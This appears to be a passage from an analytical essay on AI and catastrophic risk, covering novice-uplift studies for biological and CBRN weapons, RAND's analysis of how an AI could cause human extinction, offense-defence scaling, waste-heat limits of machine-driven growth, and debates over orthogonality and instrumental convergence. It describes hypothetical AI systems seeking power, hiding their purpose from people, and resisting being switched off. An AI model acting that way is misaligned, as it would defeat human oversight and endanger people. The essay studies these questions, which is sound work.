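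Only 57 people took part, and knowing whether they had AI might have affected their effort. But even considerable bias would not explain all of a fourfold difference. Together with the laboratory trial, the study suggested that AI could supply knowledge but not the practised skill that scientists call tacit knowledge.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task involved a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so inexperience with the equipment looked like the main obstacle. But many had asked for several options and later used the wrong one. Only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success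 rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

Bad advice from the models partly explains the null result of 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also handle badly worded questions better. A new trial still might not find a large effect, because some people who had the wrong plan might have failed at the physical work even with the right one. But the 2025 result is now poor evidence about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

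Some biosecurity researchers think safety assessments relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) gives the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but we can't learn much from it about how many others tried and failed. Making explosives is also a different problem from making viruses.

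Other 2026 studies tested planning and gave mixed results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked people with minimal scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group worked without AI, another had it from the start, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the AI-assisted plans earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive substances. Such a weapon could contaminate part of a city, but unlike a pathogen, it cannot multiply and spread from person to person, so this improvement raises the risk of local disasters more than the risk of a global one.

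In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using either a pre-release version of the AI model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The developers concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial cannot support so firm a conclusion. It was small, one participant's result differed greatly from the rest, and the two models were compared only with each other, so it could not show how much either improved on the internet alone.

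### Killing many and killing everyone

A successful attack by one of these people could still fall far short of ending civilisation. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

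Vermeer's team expected a nuclear war to be catastrophic but to leave survivors. The nine nuclear-armed states have just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all at the places that would burn most, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland.

In the team's analysis, disease came closer to being able to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach total lethality. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they learned of the outbreak, and the AI would have to reach every one of them.

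The third route was through the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to produce that much without international monitors discovering and stopping it.

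Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction by any route, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed. Thinking faster helps with planning and persuasion, but much less with running factories or reaching remote islands. A human group with AI's help would find it even harder to carry on after the collapse, because its members would need food and medicine while they hunted for survivors.

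This is good evidence that extinction is much harder to cause than mass killing, but it only partly addresses existential catastrophe, because a few thousand survivors might revive the species without ever rebuilding a civilisation. The team also assessed the routes separately, whereas an attacker or a war might combine them.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider a wider range of outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They divide each path to disaster into steps that must all happen: a hazard causes real damage, the damage spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI can help someone make a weapon establishes only an early part of the path.

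Sienicki and Sienicki agree with RAND on that point but differ on what counts as danger. RAND's four requirements describe an AI acting on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse as a separate path, in which people could do severe harm even with a system that has little autonomy and works exactly as its makers intended. They give no probabilities and test no particular weapon, so their framework is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for judging how likely disaster is.

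If the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5% a year, as in the calculation about 1,000 actors, and one catastrophe in a hundred leads to permanent collapse, the chance of permanent collapse is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The world would also suffer about ten catastrophes in that century. Each later one would hit a civilisation that might not have recovered from the one before, so the chance of it causing permanent collapse would probably rise above one in a hundred.

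### When attack and defence both grow

Defenders can use fast minds too, so the effect on risk depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend. One measure of the balance, from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. If it takes $2 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is one half. A higher figure would mean that attacking is easier.

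Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio, which earlier writers often treated as fixed, can change when both sides spend more. A country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because an invader can go round it. If the country doubles its spending and completes the wall, the invader may need far more than double the force. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its eastern fortifications, along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

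Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels, extra investment lets attackers find more places that nobody has protected. At high levels, the defender can cover nearly all of them. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

An article in War on the Rocks uses software flaws to illustrate how an attacker's advantage can grow and then shrink as both sides become more capable. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them independently. If each finds 10%, the attacker can expect to know of nine flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds half, that number rises to 25. At 90% it is back to nine, and at 99% it is about one.

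But a determined attacker may need only one flaw. If each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender has missed. The chance falls below 10% only when each finds about 99.9%. Where a single missed flaw could lead to catastrophe, defenders may have to find nearly every flaw before growth makes the world safer.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Attackers used to need skilled people for most stages of a cyberattack, which limited how many attacks they could carry out. AI could remove that limit. A hospital with old computers and a small technical staff could then face many more attacks, even as the best-protected companies became safer.

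*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It finds no single answer, because AI would strengthen some parts of attack and defence and leave others unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't follow their pattern, though defence against drone swarms might.

Biology could favour either attackers or defenders. If defenders need a separate vaccine for every pathogen an attacker might design, they may never cover them all. Cleaner indoor air and good masks would work against many airborne diseases at once, including ones nobody has yet seen, but people would still have to install air-cleaning equipment in millions of buildings.

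### Protective technology first

If attackers gain the advantage at some stages and defenders at others, the order in which technologies arrive matters. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which would have a very different effect if it came before many countries had long-range missiles than if it came after. Bostrom likewise says a vulnerability closes when a protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent.

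Suppose a dangerous tool becomes available five years before the defence against it, and until then the 1,000 actors have between them a 9.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those five years is about 39%. If the defence came five years sooner, or the tool five years later, that danger would never arise. A government could achieve this without stopping science, by paying for the defence first or restricting the tool until the defence was ready.

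Bostrom suggests some restrictions of this kind. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, limit access to the most advanced instruments and leave the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies. These measures would slow some honest research, but far less than the worldwide surveillance he thinks would be needed to protect against every possible black ball. They would also remain useful if AI gave novices expert advice, because the novices would still need materials.

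Even with faster thinking, a weapon could be ready before the defence against it. A fast mind could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. If the weapon needed less physical work than the defence, faster thinking would help the attacker more, because slow physical steps limit how much it can speed up a project (Amdahl's law). Governments could shorten the delay by building spare factories and agreeing on rules for trials in advance.

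Some dangers might have no defence. Nielsen calls these dominant recipes for ruin, and gives the deliberately far-fetched example of a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection against such a recipe would be to avoid the research that leads to it. Nobody can be sure in advance which research that is, and people who search for dangers in order to prevent them may be the first to find one.

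Protective technology can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. *You don’t understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that missile defences can be highly destabilising, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. A good shield weakens deterrence, so rivals may feel pressure to strike before it is finished. The essay treats biotechnology as a partial exception. Cleaner air in one country's schools threatens nobody, but a secret vaccine might, because a state that had protected its own people could release the disease more safely. Sharing the vaccine abroad would remove most of that advantage.

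## Would a faster economy ruin the Earth's environment?

Ordinary production damages the environment even when nobody intends harm, and fast minds could greatly increase how much an economy produces in a calendar year. They could do harm in four ways. Their computers use electricity and water. Their work could make the whole economy grow, with more mining, building and burning of fuel. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which would eventually warm the planet even if every power station were clean. Finally, artificial minds don't eat or breathe, so they could carry on in conditions that would kill people.

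### Electricity and water for computing

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which gathers energy statistics for governments. That is about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 share at about 1.5%.

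Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and those built for AI used 50% more. But most of the growth in world electricity demand still came from industry, household appliances and commercial buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world total. In an earlier high forecast, cited in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, the share reached about 4.4% by 2035.

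The IEA expects the resulting emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity. This implies roughly 175 million tonnes now, about 0.5% of the 38 billion tonnes that the world's energy use releases each year.

Data centres account for an even smaller share of the world's water use. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that they use about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is roughly 0.014% of the four million billion litres of fresh water the world withdraws each year, mostly for farming. A large data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry district, which is a reason to build it elsewhere. At their present size, data centres are a minor part of the world's environmental problems.

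### The rebound effect

Data centres may not stay that small, even if computing becomes far more efficient. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If use grows by a larger factor than efficiency, total consumption rises. This extreme case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

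AI may be such a case. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same tasks would have needed at most a tenth as much electricity in 2025 as in 2024, but AI data centres used one and a half times as much. The amount of work must therefore have grown about fifteenfold, if each task is weighted by the energy it would have needed in 2024.

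Much of that growth came from new kinds of work. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If simple AI answers replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than four terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Better models would have attracted users even at the old price, so some of the increase is not strictly a rebound.

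Richard Heinberg, an environmental writer, applied this reasoning to the whole economy in a 2023 essay for Common Dreams. He expected AI to be "a significant accelerator of everything we humans are already doing", as money, metal weapons, writing and fossil fuels had been before it. He thinks humanity is already in overshoot, using up nature faster than it can recover. He points to the loss of tens of billions of tonnes of topsoil a year, and to wild animal populations that have shrunk by an average of 70% in fifty years. If society is heading for collapse, AI would bring it on sooner and leave less time to prevent it.

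This is the amplification argument applied to the environment, and its strength depends on how much extra growth AI causes. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) describes one mechanism, in which companies would release new products more often, so people would throw away old ones sooner and factories would use more materials. But the IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise the world's energy demand by only 1% to 4% by 2035. Most of the growth would be in services in rich countries, which need little extra energy, and energy policy would matter far more. On those figures, AI would speed up environmental damage only slightly. However, the figures are for AI that helps people with their existing jobs, not for an economy in which machines build more machines.

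### Robots that build robots

The supply of workers limits how fast an economy can grow today, because a worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. An industrial explosion would remove that limit, because robots would build more robots and the economy could grow as fast as its machinery copied itself.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole set of factories, mines and power plants copies itself about once a year at first. In the third, tiny machines assemble products atom by atom and might copy themselves within days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the natural resources that might run short. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman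 on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that a doubling time of a few months could be conservative, since some living things copy themselves in days. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower version, which uses existing factory technology, the doubling time is about two and a half years.

These are estimates for technology that nobody has built. No factory today makes all its own parts, and a bacterium, unlike a factory, finds its materials dissolved around it. Slow steps would also cause delays, though they need not limit the rate of growth. If a mine takes three years to open and industry doubles every year, builders could start enough mines now for an industry eight times as large, but they would have to devote more of their robots to mining. Delays would be harder to avoid in the first stages. Makers of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips already cannot keep up with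 demand from data centres, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

Carbon would be the first danger if such growth did happen. If the economy's energy use grew by 30% a year, doubling about every two years and eight months, and the mix of fuels stayed the same, the world would emit about 1,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in ten years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every thousand billion tonnes, so this would add more than 0.8°C. After 16 years the added warming would be about 4.3°C.

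The fuel mix would probably change, however. Robots that can build factories can also build solar panels, and at that rate of growth, coal mines would soon be harder to multiply than panels. A very fast economy might therefore solve its carbon problem, perhaps late, but it would still have to get rid of its heat.

### The waste-heat limit

The energy that cars, computers and lamps use eventually becomes heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so extra heat raises the Earth's temperature until the planet loses energy as fast as it gains it.

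Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a figure of about 23 terawatts and compares it with the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. The heat from human energy use is less than 0.02% of the heat from that sunlight. It makes cities noticeably warmer but has almost no effect on the planet's average temperature.

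Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or about 2.4 watts per square metre, would warm the planet by about 0.6°C before feedbacks. The energy a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth, which radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvin (−18°C), has to warm by only about a quarter of 1% to radiate 1% more. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, would make the warming larger. Greenhouse gases from human activity now add 2.7 watts per square metre (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*).

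One per cent of 120,000 terawatts is 1,200 terawatts, 60 times what people use now. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches that level in ln 60 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 140 years at 3% growth and about 16 years at 30%.

Balbi and Lingam apply the same law to the Earth's surface temperature of 288 kelvin, which gives 0.7°C of warming for the first 1%. They name three more serious thresholds. Research they cite suggests that a rapid warming of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C of warming, the planet would enter a moist greenhouse, in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the oceans slowly escape into space. The table gives the time to reach each threshold from today's 20 terawatts.

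| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | 3% growth a year | 30% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6–0.7°C | 139 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| 8.6% | 6°C | 211 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| 18% | 12°C | 236 years | 27 years | 10 years |
| 72% | 42°C | 283 years | 32 years | 12 years |

At 30% annual growth, warming would go from barely noticeable to deadly across much of the world in eleven years. It might take longer, because the oceans take decades to warm fully.

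Other calculations agree on the rough timing. Balbi and Lingam found that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of starting to industrialise. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), used the historical rate of 2.3% a year, a tenfold increase per century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, replaced his simple equation with results from detailed climate models. In those models, 10% to 21% more sunlight is enough to start a runaway greenhouse, which would boil the oceans. Murphy's growth rate would produce that much heat in about 300 years. The last row of the table is therefore too optimistic, because the planet could become permanently lethal at around the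 level of the second or third row.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give a much shorter time. AI's demand for electricity has recently grown by about 15% a year, and they calculate that at that rate the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. But their calculation starts from the energy used by the entire world economy, most of which is growing far more slowly. Data centres today use only 1/360 of that energy, and starting from their use would lengthen the time to about 106 years. This adds only 39 years because the growth is exponential. The more doubtful assumption is that anything could grow by 15% a year for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth, including the price of electricity and better chips.

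Murphy says his calculation is meant to illustrate an absurdity, and that energy use will probably peak long before waste heat matters, perhaps within decades. That is a fair judgement about an economy of people. The table's right-hand columns also assume that energy use keeps growing, but it would only have to do so for ten to thirty years.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms or underground, so all of it adds heat to the Earth's surface. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have turned into heat anyway. As Balbi and Lingam explain, the panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected into space.

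A patch of pale desert that receives 1,000 watts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it absorbs 700 watts. A solar panel in the same spot that reflects 10% absorbs 900 watts and turns 200 of them into electricity. All 900 watts end up as heat somewhere, so the panel adds 200 watts of heat while supplying 200 watts of power. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds 600 watts of heat to supply the same power. Over dark ground that already reflects only 10%, the panel would add no heat.

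Solar power could therefore delay each row of the table. At 30% growth, cutting the heat per unit of electricity to a third adds about four years, and cutting it to a tenth adds nine. But an economy cannot collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth, and finding space for the panels would become a problem sooner. Panels that turn a fifth of the light hitting them into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface to convert 5% of the sunlight that reaches it, and land makes up only 29% of that surface.

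Engineers could also block some sunlight with reflective particles or mirrors in space. Blocking 1% would cancel the first 1% of waste heat, but with 30% annual growth, the shade would have to block 10% within nine years. This would also reduce the light reaching plants and solar panels.

### Can an economy grow without the damage?

Some economies have grown while their emissions fell. According to the European Commission, the European Union's net greenhouse-gas emissions were 37% lower in 2023 than in 1990, while its economy had grown by 68%. Moving factories abroad can cause part of such a fall, and Murphy cites a study which found that it caused much of Switzerland's apparent progress. But imports are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, since European power stations also replaced much of their coal.

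The evidence for the whole world is less encouraging. Renewable generation should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That is more than ten times the yearly growth in data centres' consumption, but the IEA expects total demand to grow by about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year between 2025 and 2027. New clean power is therefore roughly keeping up with new demand, without replacing much of the coal already in use. If AI raised demand faster than builders could add clean power, fossil fuels would probably supply the difference. Some data-centre developers in the United States are already building their own gas-fired generators rather than waiting for a grid connection.

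AI can also cut emissions. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated that by 2035 it could reduce emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year. That is 9 to 15 times what the IEA expects data centres to emit. The savings would come from changes such as better-managed power grids, better meat substitutes and cheaper electric cars. These are potential savings that depend on people adopting the changes, while data centres are already producing emissions.

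The IEA's later, more cautious estimate is that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers use, if companies overcome obstacles such as poor data and a lack of skilled staff. AI-driven growth might add about as much to demand, 1% to 4%, so the two could nearly cancel out. For the next decade, the evidence supports neither Heinberg's fear nor the hope that AI will fix the climate by itself.

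Over longer periods, the effect depends on whether the economy can keep growing without using more energy. Abbot and Malani calculate the growth rate of energy use by adding the growth rates of population and income per person, then subtracting the growth rate of output per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020 those rates were 1.54%, 1.73% and 1.2% a year, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If population levelled off and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If incomes also grew a little more slowly, the economy might never reach that limit.

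That reprieve depends on the human population levelling off, as demographers expect. But robots and artificial minds are workers too, and their population could double every year. Efficiency gains of 1.2% a year would hardly matter against that. Fast minds would raise efficiency more quickly, with a great deal of room to do so in computing but less elsewhere. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit.

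The remaining option is to move industry off the planet. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) treats this as the only lasting answer, because even carbon-free energy produces heat. Computing is the easiest industry to move, since its product weighs nothing. Shulman imagines billions of artificial researchers running on chips in orbit and sending drug designs back to Earth, while their waste heat stays in space. He puts the energy and cooling available in the rest of the solar system at about two billion times the Earth's. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch data centres into orbit. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain from such plans.

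Industry would have to start moving off Earth early. If it grew by 30% a year, it could produce lethal levels of heat within about 25 years, and almost all of it would have to be off Earth by then.

### Minds that do not need a living planet

In an economy run by people, environmental damage eventually slows the growth that causes it. Workers fall ill, harvests fail and output drops. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, put this brake into a mathematical model. If the temperature is ΔT degrees above today's, the share of output lost is

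1 − 1 / (1 + 0.0045 × ΔT²).

The loss is 14% at 6°C, 39% at 12°C, and 89% at 42°C. Growth slows as the planet heats up, and so does heat production. The economy ends up stagnant or growing slowly, but doesn't necessarily collapse.

The figure of 0.0045 comes from research on the human economy, which includes farms and outdoor workers. Machines might be far less sensitive to warming. Chips normally run at temperatures that would burn a hand, and robots don't need crops. If the figure for a machine economy were a tenth as large, 12°C of warming would reduce its output by only 6%. Warming would then hardly slow growth, which could continue through temperatures that people could not survive. Hot air does make cooling more expensive, and storms and floods damage power lines, but the limits for machines are well beyond those for humans.

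Competition for land could hurt people before the heat did. A hectare of good farmland feeds perhaps ten people. Covered with solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre, it would supply 400 kilowatts. That could power 20,000 artificial minds if they ever became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, and 200 even if they needed a hundred times as much energy. Each might earn more than a farmer, so their owners could outbid farmers for the land.

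This involves no malice, and the owners of the machines might be people. People with shares in the machine economy could probably afford food at almost any price, while those who lived by selling their work could not. Governments could prevent this by reserving land for farms and forests, as many already do. Their control over such rules would depend on how much power they kept over the machines and their owners. Uploads would remember forests and might have living relatives, which may give them a reason to protect the biosphere, but they would no longer need it.

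### Ruin or decline?

Damage on the scale that AI causes now, or would cause by speeding up a human economy, is much more likely to weaken civilisation than to end it. RAND's study of extinction found that ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live. In Curtis and Lugauer's main simulation, waste heat cuts output per person in 2300 to a third of what it would otherwise be, though people are still many times richer than today. However, the model leaves out tipping points and assumes that people save and invest the same way no matter how hot it gets.

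A civilisation weakened by environmental damage is more vulnerable to other threats. Failed harvests and mass migration give states more to fight over and less money for public health. If environmental stress raised a civilisation's hazard rate by half, a 90% chance of surviving the century would fall to about 85%. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it may be the main way environmental damage contributes to an existential catastrophe.

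The environment itself could destroy civilisation only if growth continued until waste heat reached something like a tenth of absorbed sunlight. Murphy's main worry about growth of any kind is that harm may appear long after its cause, so an economy can overshoot a safe level before anyone feels the effect. Faster growth makes this worse. In the ten years after waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, an economy growing by 3% a year would raise it to 1.3%, and one growing by 30% a year would raise it to nearly 14%, while the oceans were still warming from the first 1%.

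People could predict the warming decades in advance with a few lines of calculation. Agreeing to stop would be harder. If ten equal powers were competing, a country that expanded its industry would get all of the output but suffer only a tenth of the harm it caused. Bostrom calls this a type 2b vulnerability, in which many actors each do a little damage. Governments took 18 years to get from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to the Paris Agreement. Unless they reached an agreement before the machines were built, at 30% growth they would have about ten years between the first degree of warming and the twelfth.

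## Would more capable minds choose to destroy less?

People who can foresee a disaster still have to want to prevent it. A common reply to the amplification argument is that more capable minds would want better things, or would at least see that destruction rarely benefits them. These are separate claims, the first about a mind's aims and the second about how well it pursues them.

### Ability and aims

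In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason discovers facts and connects causes with effects, but cannot by itself make anyone want anything. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and that wish does not come from arithmetic. Hume thought a person could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without making any error of reasoning.

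On this view, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. A more capable mind would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so it would be less likely to start a war over a false alarm, but also less likely to mishandle a war it wanted.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied the distinction to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis could therefore be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, because a brilliant planner might lack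 the faculty needed to grasp them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker starts from nearly the same premise but reaches a comforting conclusion. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks people who fear a machine takeover are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence in general, when natural selection produced that psychology in one species of primate. He also expected engineers to have plenty of time to build in safeguards, because progress in AI was slow.

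That forecast now looks wrong, but Pinker's point about motives still holds. It shows only that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not bring a wish to protect anyone either. If aims and ability are independent, we cannot tell from a mind's speed whether it will be destructive. Optimists and pessimists both need a further premise about where its aims come from. An upload would get them from a person, and an AI from its training and its users' orders. Pinker's reassurance does not cover a general who already wants to win a war and has an obedient AI to help.

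*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. It argues that evolved intelligence is closely tied to values, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for animals, but Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, including ones that did not evolve. In any case, the values that evolution gave humans include rivalry and revenge as well as compassion.

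### Why many aims lead to power

Even a harmless goal might lead to harmful behaviour. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain things help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. People would be in its way because they use land and electricity and might switch it off.

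Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, approaches this question mathematically by giving an agent random goals. In a simple case, one door leads to a single outcome and a second door lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will prefer the second door 75% of the time. Having more options is a form of power, so most random goals favour power in this case.

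But Tarsney also proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A fortune and a seat in parliament are both forms of power, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. He concludes that the thesis contains "an element of truth" but may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A mind much faster than all its rivals might be such an agent.

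An agent can find power useful without being willing to sacrifice everything else it values to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that nobody has shown that a wide range of AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

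One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task, but Thorstad is right that something being useful to a system doesn't by itself show that the system would pursue it at any cost. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes the sensible argument that such criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what experiments have to show.

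The amplification argument requires much less than the total takeover Thorstad has in mind. Governments mostly want limited amounts of territory, wealth and influence, yet they have fought two world wars. Artificial minds that wanted power no more than people do could still cause enormous damage.

### Pinker's escalator of reason

Pinker also argues from history for optimism. In *A History of Violence* (2011), he said that genocide, war, torture, slavery and many other kinds of violence had declined dramatically. One cause he proposes is an "escalator of reason". As Big Think summarises it, abstract thinking helps people step back from their own point of view and see moral questions in more universal terms. Psychologists call the rise in average intelligence test scores through the twentieth century the Flynn effect, and Pinker suggests that a "moral Flynn effect" accompanied it. If he is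 right, more capable minds might be even more peaceful.

In a talk described on a World Bank blog, Pinker attributed the decline to trade, democracy and international institutions as well as to reason. All of these grew in the same decades as the test scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from better reasoning.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb doubt that the risk of large wars has fallen at all. War deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of them. Suppose 99 wars kill 100,000 people each and one kills 50 million. The average is about 600,000 deaths per war, but someone who had seen only the 99 smaller wars would put it at 100,000. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives their conclusion that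 the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, and that people who rely on yearly changes in the average underestimate it.

Large wars are also so rare that a long gap between them is only weak evidence that they have become less likely. Cirillo writes in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. If wars on the scale of the Second World War happened at random, once a century on average, there would be a 44% chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had halved, the chance would be 67%.

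The criticism leaves Pinker's claim about large wars unproven, but not refuted. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) counts only five large wars between states in the post-war decades up to 2003, or about one every 12.8 years, and examines whether constant risk could have produced so few. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but cites other researchers who found a downward trend.

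The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and eight of them were between states (Africanews, 2026). Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people that year, the most since 1994, according to *UCDP*, a summary of conflict data from Uppsala University (Gunnarsson, 2026). One year cannot overturn a trend that Pinker measures over centuries, but it shows that the trend can reverse while people's tools for thinking improve.

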